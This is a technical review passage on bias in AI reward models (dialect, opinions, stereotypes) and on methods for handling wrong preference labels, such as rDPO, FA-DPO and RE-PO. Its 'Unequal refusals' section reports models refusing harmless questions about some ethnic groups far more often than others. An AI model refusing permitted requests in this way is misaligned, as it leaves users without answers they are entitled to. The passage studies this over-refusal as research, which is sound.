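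If a reward model agrees with three groups on 66%, 63% and 58% of pairs, its disparity is 8 points.

Other researchers compare scores on matched texts, such as the same answer written in a dialect and in standard English. Reward models use different scales, so researchers usually report the average gap in standard deviations, a statistic called Cohen's $d$. The comparison requires no labels, but it assumes the two texts differ only in dialect.

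A third measure uses opinion surveys. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had reward models score every possible answer to a survey question and converted the scores to percentages by dividing each answer's $e^{\text{score}}$ by the total. When the answers have a natural order, the alignment between the reward model and a group is

$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

averaged over all questions. $N$ is the number of answers, and $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is how far the percentages would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Say a group splits 40–30–20–10 over four answers and the reward model's percentages are 10–20–30–40. Then $W$ is 1 and the alignment is 0.67.

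### Dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They removed the programming examples from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in the remaining 1,843 examples, applying ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules.

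All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten texts. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234". When the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored "1234" higher.

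Every reward model also scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The dialect of the prompt made little difference, as the mainstream answer scored 0.39 to 0.96 higher after a mainstream prompt and 0.34 to 0.85 higher after a dialect prompt. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer in mainstream English no matter how the user writes. Not every user would object to this, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

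The result was different for texts written by people. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets and their translations into mainstream English, six reward models favored the mainstream version, nine favored the dialect and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts, whereas reward models normally score answers to prompts. But the texts rewritten by software were also unusual. Speakers of the dialect rated the software's versions of social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One rewritten answer in the experiment contains the word "uploat", so some of the penalty may be for strange spelling.

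*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared dialect with random noise in finished language models rather than reward models. Nine small open models lost 3.09 percentage points of accuracy when reasoning problems were written in African American Language. Random character changes and translation into other languages lowered their accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 points. For these models, at least, unfamiliar spelling does not explain the whole loss.

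Mire and colleagues suggest that preference datasets contain too little of the dialect, and an automatic dialect classifier detected little of it there. But they trained no reward models, so they could not test whether adding labels on dialect texts would close the gap. They also assumed that the better answer to a mainstream prompt remained better after translation. Some of RewardBench's "better" answers were labeled that way because they came from the stronger of two language models, not because an annotator chose them.

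The base models are also a plausible cause. Elle's 2026 experiments found that nine base models predicted African American Language less well than mainstream English, even before any post-training. The average loss was 0.56 higher per token (a word or piece of a word), so the models gave each token about 1.75 times less probability. A reward model built from one of them starts out worse at processing the dialect, regardless of who labels its training data.

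### Opinions and stereotypes

For the survey comparison, Elle tested seven reward models on 493 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, with answers from 60 social groups. How well the reward models matched people overall depended mostly on the choice of model. But the ranking of groups by how well they were matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were worse at matching some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

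This order may depend more on how evenly each group is divided than on whose opinions the reward models favor. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score will have nearly equal percentages. Compared with an even split over four answers, an evenly divided group has an alignment of 1, while a group that splits 70–10–10–10 has an alignment of 0.70. Such reward models would therefore all seem closest to the most evenly divided groups, and far from people with extreme views, without favoring anyone's opinions. Ranking the groups by their distance from an even split would show whether the same order appears.

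Elle also looked for stereotypes using BBQ, a test of social bias. In one BBQ story, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of an explosion, and the question is who planted the bomb. Unless the story adds more evidence, the right answer is "unknown". Two of the seven reward models tended to give the highest score to the stereotyped answer, and two others to "unknown".

A second test, StereoSet, has reward models choose among a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one. UltraRM, which was among the most accurate on BBQ, consistently favored the stereotypes. Three others chose each option about equally often, even irrelevant sentences such as "My dog wants a walk" after a description of a man from the Middle East. Their results are hard to interpret as evidence about stereotypes, because a reward model that cannot reject an irrelevant sentence may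 be failing at the task itself.

Elle tried three ways of describing the person whose opinions the scores should reflect: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question and answer about the person's background. The descriptions had small effects on alignment (0.06 to 0.15), and the scores usually fit the group better without them. On StereoSet, the descriptions made two reward models more likely to favor stereotypes and one less likely.

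These results do not show where the opinions came from, because Elle did not train reward models on different labels. They also describe an older generation of reward models, since most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024.

### When groups ask different questions

People from different groups often ask about different things, which comparisons of matched texts don't capture. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) therefore compared reward model scores on different prompts for each group in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. Their groups were researchers in eight disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt asked for the abstract of a paper with a given title, and the answer was the paper's real abstract. They assumed that, with 2,000 papers per discipline, the abstracts were equally good on average across disciplines, and that a fair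 reward model would give every discipline the same average score.

In each of the eight reward models, at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of disciplines had significantly different average scores. The largest gap between disciplines was 10% and 12% of the model's average score for the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, and between 40% and 263% for the other six. Song and colleagues concluded that better reward models are fairer.

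However, such a gap need not affect anyone. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could give every answer to a physics question 5 extra points without changing its loss. The policy would not change either, because it would get those points whatever it answered. The gap would matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example by pooling answers to many prompts and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones, since physics answers would then displace economics answers.

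The comparison between better and worse reward models has the same weakness. If two disciplines average 1 and 2 points, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 points to every score shrinks the gap to 9% of the mean, although the reward model would still train the same policy. Song and colleagues also compared the differences between disciplines with the variation within them, and on that statistic the top-ranked reward model was the second most unequal of the eight.

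A better test of fairness between disciplines would pair each abstract with a flawed version and check whether the reward model picks the sound one as often in economics as in physics. Elle's 2026 study needs a similar correction. It had ten reward models score the same answer to two versions of each problem, one in mainstream English and one in African American Language. Scores were 0.43 points higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and 0.14 points higher for the dialect on planning problems. Because the prompts differ, these scores don't show which answers a policy would learn to give.

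Audits of language models' decisions have run into the same difficulty. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), the groups had different applications, so those with Black names started from a lower baseline (2.96 against 3.39). This made the raw scores for reworded applications seem to reverse a racial contrast.

Matched texts can also mislead when a model is given them side by side. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 language models to divide $10,000 among people in need. When the people visibly differed only in race or gender, nearly all the models split the money equally. When their circumstances differed as well, the median model split it equally in only 2% of the cases that varied race. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found the opposite effect for dialect, with more bias when a model was given both versions together. Neither effect should distort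 the scores of a reward model that is given one answer at a time, but both could affect a language model that acts as a judge.

### Agreement with real users

Li and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing answers to the same prompt and using people's own ratings. They took conversations from PRISM, whose roughly 1,500 participants had reported their age, religion, country and other characteristics, and measured how often nine reward models agreed with the participants' ratings.

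| Characteristic | Disparity across the nine reward models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most. The sizes of the gaps are weak evidence for this, because each gap is the maximum difference between groups, which tends to grow with the number of groups. If a reward model's true agreement rate were 60% for every group, and each group supplied 400 pairs, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points among three genders and 7.5 points among ten religions. One of the nine reward models had a religious gap of 10.1 points that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.22$). The other eight religious gaps were significant, as were eight of the nine for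 location, so chance does not explain the overall pattern.

Inconsistent ratings, like those Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM, could explain part of the disparity. If members of one group pick the answer they really prefer 90% of the time and members of another do so 75% of the time, even a perfect reward model would have a disparity of 15 points. Participants also chose their own topics, and some topics produce pairs of answers that are harder to judge.

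Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, compared with −7.1 for a Muslim and −7.2 for a Buddhist. Answers written as someone from the United States averaged −5.3, compared with −6.1 for someone from Latin America and the Caribbean. The scores are comparable because the questions were the same for every group, but they reflect GPT-4o's impression of each group. If GPT-4o wrote vaguer or more stereotyped answers for Buddhists, a reward model could give those answers lower scores for that reason.

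The researchers attribute the gaps to who supplies preference data, suggesting, for example, that people in richer regions use chatbots more. This is a guess, because they did not have the backgrounds of the annotators behind the nine reward models. One comparison in their results suggests that the training data matters. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B share a base model but learned from different preference datasets, and their religious disparities were 14.9 and 9.9 points. However, the datasets may differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels.

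#### Attempts at repair

Li and colleagues' repair, FaRM, continues training a reward model on pairs of these GPT-4o answers, each written for a different group, and minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a_1) - r_\theta(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the scores of the two groups' answers together. The second keeps the reward model's parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, a reward model could satisfy the first perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

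The average disparity fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one small reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in another. Scores on the four parts of RewardBench fell by 3 to 11 points. A reward model that gets worse for everyone will also have a smaller disparity, since one that guessed at random would agree with every group half the time. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the models had served badly, which would be a real improvement. But they tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the one that did best on the test data, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

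Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a fairness requirement while the reward model is learning from labels. They adapt three standard definitions, all based on the probability that the reward model gives to the human-preferred answer:

- Demographic parity requires the average probability to be nearly the same for every group.
- Equalized odds requires this separately for the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and the pairs it ranks wrongly.
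- Their version of counterfactual fairness requires it among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age.

Their reward models trained with the first requirement were less biased on ambiguous BBQ questions than the language models they started from. Bias fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B and from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini. Accuracy on those questions fell by less than a point for Gemma and rose for Phi. However, training on PRISM labels without the requirement might also have reduced the bias, so the comparison doesn't isolate the requirement's effect.

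Choi and colleagues also present a theorem that a fairer reward model produces a policy at least as fair, apart from a small error. Their proof outline relies on the idea that optimizing a fairer reward cannot give a less fair policy, which is nearly the claim itself. There is reason to doubt the claim, because a reward model could rank 80% of pairs correctly for each of two groups while its mistakes for one group all involve answers that the policy often writes. In their main tests, the reward model chose among ready-made answers or picked the best of ten, so these tests do not show what happens when a policy trains on its scores.

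### The same labels on different base models

Researchers have to hold the labels fixed to find out how much the base model contributes to a reward model's scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had noticed a difference between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama favored "Freedom".

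The pattern extended to ten leading reward models and 54 wordings of the prompt. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while models built on Gemma gave relatively higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way before any preference training.

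Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models using the same labels and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, about the number of helpfulness comparisons in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many pairs. Another team's reward models had a clear gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

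This is the strongest evidence that labels alone do not determine a reward model's values. Labels still matter, since more of them reduced the difference. Christian and colleagues mainly studied one-word answers about love and success, though, and it is unclear how much of a gap between dialects or religions comes from the base model. Training several base models on labels from several groups of annotators could show how much of the gap depends on the base model and how much on the annotators.

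### Unequal refusals

An unfair reward model matters to users only if the policy learns its preferences. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues that compared language models before and after preference training and found that the training improved performance more for some countries than for others. Because each model served as its own baseline, pretraining alone cannot explain the change, though the prompts or the annotators could.

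Finished models also handle dialects unequally. Elle found in 2026 that every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately about problems in African American Language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that after the text "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". Neither study compared the models before and after preference training, so the bias could come from any stage of training.

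Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, traced a bias from a dataset into trained models. They audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset. As part of the audit, they read 4,200 of the replies that annotators had judged less harmful and sorted them into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem.
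- 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won because the other reply was worse.

One researcher judged each reply, so another reader might judge some of them differently. The annotators may still have chosen well, since a string of punctuation marks is a better choice than a racist joke. The problem arises when developers treat the preferred reply as a good answer, as they do when they use preferred replies for supervised fine-tuning.

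Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appeared more often in prompts from the harmlessness part, where annotators were trying to provoke bad behavior. "Old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part.

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models, chosen because they had no previous safety training, on the preferred replies and then with DPO. They used the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms. The table gives the share of *safe* prompts that each model refused in a standard test of excessive caution:

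| Model | Helpfulness only | Full dataset | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

The full dataset made the models safer in one sense, raising their refusals of unsafe prompts from about 1% or less to between 44% and 63%. But the models also refused safe prompts about some groups more often than others. The researchers tested this by inserting each identity term into the same 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, compared with 30% for young people and 20% for older people.

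Some of these "refusals" may have been apologies for not understanding. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models had also learned to make such apologies, which resembled the failed replies that annotators had preferred. Either way, the user gets no answer to a harmless question about African Americans.

Flawed labels explain only part of the unequal refusals. The filter removed whole prompts and left the remaining labels unchanged, and two of the three models then refused fewer safe prompts. This suggests that the models had learned to associate group names with prompts that call for refusal. They could learn this from sensible labels if most training prompts that mention Muslims are hostile. But the filter also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, and it left less training data, so removing the same number of prompts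 at random would have been a useful comparison. If the choice of prompts is the main cause, relabelling the dataset with better annotators would not fix the unequal refusals, but adding ordinary questions about the same groups might.

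## What wrong labels do and how training can correct for them

Some labels are mistakes, which researchers call label noise. An annotator may click the wrong button or skim a long answer, and so record a choice she would reject on reflection. These errors may be random or follow a pattern, for example if annotators make mistakes more often on long answers. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why random errors harm training less than one might expect.

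### Why margins shrink before rankings change

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and random errors reverse 16.3% of the labels. A then gets the correct labels from people who prefer A and the reversed labels from people who prefer B, which together make up $0.8 \times 0.837 + 0.2 \times 0.163$, or 70.2%, of all labels. The score gap that fits the labels falls from $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ to $\ln(0.702/0.298) = 0.86$, but A still scores higher.

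More generally, if a share $p$ of people prefer A and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flip, the recorded share $q$ satisfies

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

When fewer than half the labels are wrong, random flips move the split of preferences between two answers closer to 50–50 but don't change which answer the majority prefers. This shrinks the reward margin, the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, but leaves their ranking the same. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the ranking, so it hardly changes.

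With unlimited labels, this would do little harm. Starting from even odds and with $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy's odds of writing A would be about 5,300 to one instead of about a million to one. But real datasets are finite, and the random error in an estimated gap doesn't shrink along with the gap. To measure the smaller gap with the same relative precision, a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.2 times as many when 16.3% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

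### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, who also ran the choice-blindness experiment, tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Wu then built reward models from two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and evaluated each on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels.

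Wu estimates that the average reward margin halved when 16.3% of labels were corrupted for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy fell much less. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, and reached chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information. A developer who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice that 10% of the labels were wrong.

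The halving points are approximate because Wu fitted a curve to five levels of corruption, including zero, and had no measurement for Gemma between 30% and 50%. The Gemma figure is also higher than the formula allows, since reversing 25% of the labels would be enough to halve any gap if a reward model fitted the label shares perfectly. Either the curve or some feature of real training must account for the difference.

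The drop in accuracy also understates how many rankings change. At 10% corruption, the DeBERTa reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because two training runs on the same labels rarely agree on every pair. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption.

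Errors on close pairs did far more damage than errors on clear ones. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clearest pairs changed DeBERTa's rankings on 23% of test pairs, and reversing the closest changed them on 40%, almost as many as with completely random labels (44%). This is worrying because annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

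Wu explains the result by arguing that close pairs account for most of a reward model's learning, which is true when the labels are correct. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the size of a label's gradient on the score gap is one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. This is 0.5 for a tied pair and only 0.05 for a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 3. But reversing the label on the second pair raises its gradient to 0.95, in the wrong direction, so by the formula alone, errors on clear pairs should do more harm. The result appeared with both language models, but only on one dataset and at one level of corruption, and the reason for it is still unclear.

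Wu tested whether weaker margins lead to worse answers by having a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and selecting the reply that each reward model scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected replies. Their advantage over randomly chosen replies shrank as corruption grew and disappeared at 50%.

The top score kept rising as the number of replies grew, even at 50% corruption. This happens with any scoring rule, including random numbers, because the highest of 64 draws tends to exceed the highest of eight. A rising top score is therefore not evidence that the answers are getting better.

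All these results measure distance from the dataset's own labels. Bai and colleagues' researchers and Wu's participants often disagreed with those labels, so a reply that the "clean" reward model scores lower may not be worse. The researchers agreed with the annotators 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong. The figure would be about 25% if all the disagreement were error and both sides erred equally often, and zero if it were all difference of opinion.

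### Why studies disagree about the harm

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect the text a language model generates. They took the labels from a large reward model and treated its scores as correct, so they knew which labels were wrong. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarize posts and continue dialogues, and counted how often its answers beat those of the model before DPO.

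When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The often-quoted loss of 30 points applies only to this range. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time. The factor $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is the lead of correct labels over wrong ones when a share $\varepsilon$ is wrong, may explain why the curve steepens. Going from no noise to 10% leaves 80% of that lead, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that remains.

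Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, reported no correlation between label quality and DPO's performance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on labels from either humans or GPT-4 Turbo, with up to 75% of the labels reversed, and scored the results with MT Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of 10.

| Labels reversed | Score with human labels | Score with GPT-4 Turbo labels |
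|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 0% | 6.72 | 6.99 |
| 25% | 6.73 | 7.01 |
| 50% | 6.70 | 7.08 |
| 75% | 6.58 | 6.98 |

With human labels, DPO did not improve the score even when every label was intact, so there was no gain for wrong labels to reduce. With GPT-4 Turbo's labels, the score rose a little, but it rose just as much when the labels were random or mostly reversed, so the information in the labels can't have caused the gain. Devanathan and colleagues later reached a score of 7.18 with human labels by changing $\beta$, but they tested only 5% noise at the new setting. Their experiment shows that DPO can fail to use labels at all, but provides little evidence about whether label quality matters when DPO works.

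How much noise a model tolerates also depends on the task. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes a simplified case in which the right response to each prompt is one of two words. The model represents each prompt as a point, and the points form two clusters, one for each correct word.

Im and Li prove that if the clusters are tight and far apart and the dataset is large, the error on new prompts stays near zero until almost half the labels are wrong. If the clusters are loose, the number of labels needed grows at least roughly in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, where $\gamma$ measures how tight they are. The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ also follows from the shrinking lead.

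Im and Li's tests with Meta's Llama models are consistent with this. The models learned to recognize statements that express a particular trait, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. Noisy labels reduced accuracy less on a trait for which the model's two clusters were further apart. A version of Llama already trained to follow instructions separated the clusters best and tolerated the most noise, while a smaller version did worst. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training to decide whether a dataset needs a method designed for noisy labels.

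The theory covers questions with one right answer. Im and Li did not test prompts like the one about the goldfish poem, so their result does not show how many wrong labels a dataset about taste can contain.

### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage. Let $\ell(A)$ be the ordinary loss for a label in favor of A, and $\ell(B)$ the loss for the reversed label. The aim is to find a corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. If the annotator really prefers A, the dataset records A with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and B with probability $\varepsilon$. The same holds with the letters swapped, which gives two equations:

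$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(A) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(B) = \ell(A)$$

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(B) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(A) = \ell(B)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, eliminates $\tilde\ell(B)$. What remains on the left is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon$ times $\tilde\ell(A)$, so

$$\tilde\ell(A) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A) - \varepsilon\,\ell(B)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

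With an error rate of 16.3%, the correction gives each label a weight of 1.24 as recorded and −0.24 with the preference reversed. When 70.2% of the labels favor A, the total weight on A is $0.702 \times 1.24 - 0.298 \times 0.24$, or 0.80, which is the true share. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed rDPO, a version of DPO with this correction, in 2024.

The correction makes training less stable. If 40% of labels are wrong, the corrected loss is three times the loss for the recorded label minus twice the loss for the reversed label, so a few unlucky labels can change the scores a lot. With the ordinary loss, a label has almost no effect once the model scores the response marked as preferred well above the other. With the corrected loss, the label keeps pushing the two scores apart, with a gradient of at least $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ in size, however wide the gap between them.

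rDPO has often done no better than ordinary DPO. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, trained Llama-3-8B with both methods on four preference datasets without adding any label errors. On all four, a separate reward model scored the rDPO answers lower on average. Nobody knows the true error rate of these datasets, and a developer who assumes too high a rate will overcorrect.

A more cautious method, cDPO, uses the weighted average $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A) + \varepsilon\,\ell(B)$ instead. This prevents the model from becoming very confident about any one label, but it moves the split further from the true one. In the example, the 70.2% split would become 63.6% instead of 80%.

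Both methods assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Someone who tampers with labels can choose which ones to change, so a correction for random errors offers little protection.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

Newer methods try to estimate errors from the data. FA-DPO, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced in *When Human Preferences Flip*, gives each pair its own error probability $\varepsilon_x$. A small model predicts this probability from the lengths of the two answers, how improbable the language model finds them, and the scores implied by the language model's own probabilities. The language model then minimizes

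$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to the recorded choice. The expression in brackets is the chance of seeing that label once possible flips are taken into account. The two models take turns learning.

This loss gives little weight to labels that contradict a confident model. If $\varepsilon_x$ is 0.163 and the language model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 5%, the label's weight in the gradient is 0.16, compared with 0.95 in ordinary DPO. If $\varepsilon_x$ is above 0.5, the gradient reverses direction, and the model learns the opposite of the label.

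With 40% of labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 79% of test pairs correctly when trained with FA-DPO, compared with 65% for ordinary DPO and 67% for the best competing method. However, Xu and colleagues generated the errors from the kinds of features that FA-DPO uses to find them, reversing every pair for which a small model of the same type gave a high enough error probability. They restricted FA-DPO to length features in this test, but the errors still followed a pattern that it could learn.

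Ordinary DPO may have learned the same pattern as if it were a preference. Reversing 30% of the labels lowered a small DPO model's accuracy from 99% to 73% on a dataset where the better answers were easy to recognize. Im and Li's theory suggests that random errors would cause a much smaller loss on such clear-cut data. FA-DPO helped less when no errors were added. On the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, a small model trained with FA-DPO ranked 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 68% for DPO, but each model's own answers beat the starting model's 67% of the time.

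RE-PO, by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead estimates how reliable each annotator is. It starts by assuming that every annotator is right with some probability $\eta$, such as 0.9. For each label, it then calculates the probability that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If the language model gives both choices equal probability ($p = 0.5$), $w$ equals the annotator's reliability, 0.9. If the model gives the recorded choice only a 5% chance, $w$ falls to 0.32. Training then uses the label with weight $w$ and the reversed label with weight $1-w$. Finally, each annotator's reliability moves toward the average $w$ of their labels, and the cycle repeats.

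RE-PO can find real labeling mistakes. In one example, the prompt asked for the topic of a text as a single number. The preferred answer gave the right number but then rambled through invented exercises, some of them wrong. The rejected answer gave the same number and a brief explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 28.5% with DPO and 35.5% with RE-PO. The training data for this comparison did not identify the annotators, so the researchers treated all the labels as one person's. When they trained on MultiPref, they could estimate the reliability of 227 annotators separately, and the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama.

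The largest gain, seven points for Mistral on the first dataset, depends on the settings. With a starting reliability of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9, the win rate was about 31%, and most of the gain disappeared. The main results use the best-performing settings, so they are probably somewhat too favorable.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training, from the labels alone. Their method, RGPO, has four steps:

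1. It assumes that every pair has a hidden true preference, which may be A, B or a tie.
2. For each annotator, it estimates how often they give each possible label when the truth is A, B or a tie. It alternates between estimating the truth from the annotators and the annotators from the truth until the two fit together.
3. It drops the pairs whose most likely truth is a tie.
4. It gives the remaining pairs more weight in DPO the more the reliable annotators agree.

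The weight in the last step is $\frac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$, where $s$ runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement, $\tanh$ is a function that levels off at 1, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight rises with $s$. With $\lambda = 1$, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if its annotators all agree and 0.59 if four equally reliable annotators split three to one.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a harder test of the same kind, from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the AlpacaEval 2 rate rose by about a point and the Arena-Hard rate fell by about a point. Removing the reliability estimates hurt performance more than removing the weights did, so most of the benefit for Llama seems to come from choosing the label for each pair and dropping the ties.

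On MultiPref, 12% of pairs counted as ties with ordinary voting and 29% with RGPO. On HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator. Each reliability score for that dataset therefore describes a position, which may combine many people's labels.

### Removing suspect labels or reversing them

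Developers can also clean a dataset before training on it. Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of doing this on four datasets, including the Helpful and Harmless dataset and HelpSteer2. Some methods used GPT-4o or a group of reward models to find labels that looked wrong, then removed those pairs or reversed their labels. Others selected pairs by simple criteria, such as prompt complexity. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and used a separate reward model to score the resulting models' answers. The table gives the average scores for seven of the 13 methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

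| Cleaning method | Helpful and Harmless | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models disagree with the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse if most of the six disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Reverse if all six disagree | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
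| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse if GPT-4o disagrees | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs whose labels conflicted with the predictions of most of the six reward models gave the best score on all four datasets. It was the only cleaning method that beat training on the original data on every dataset. Of the 52 results from testing 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, 30 were worse than training without cleaning.

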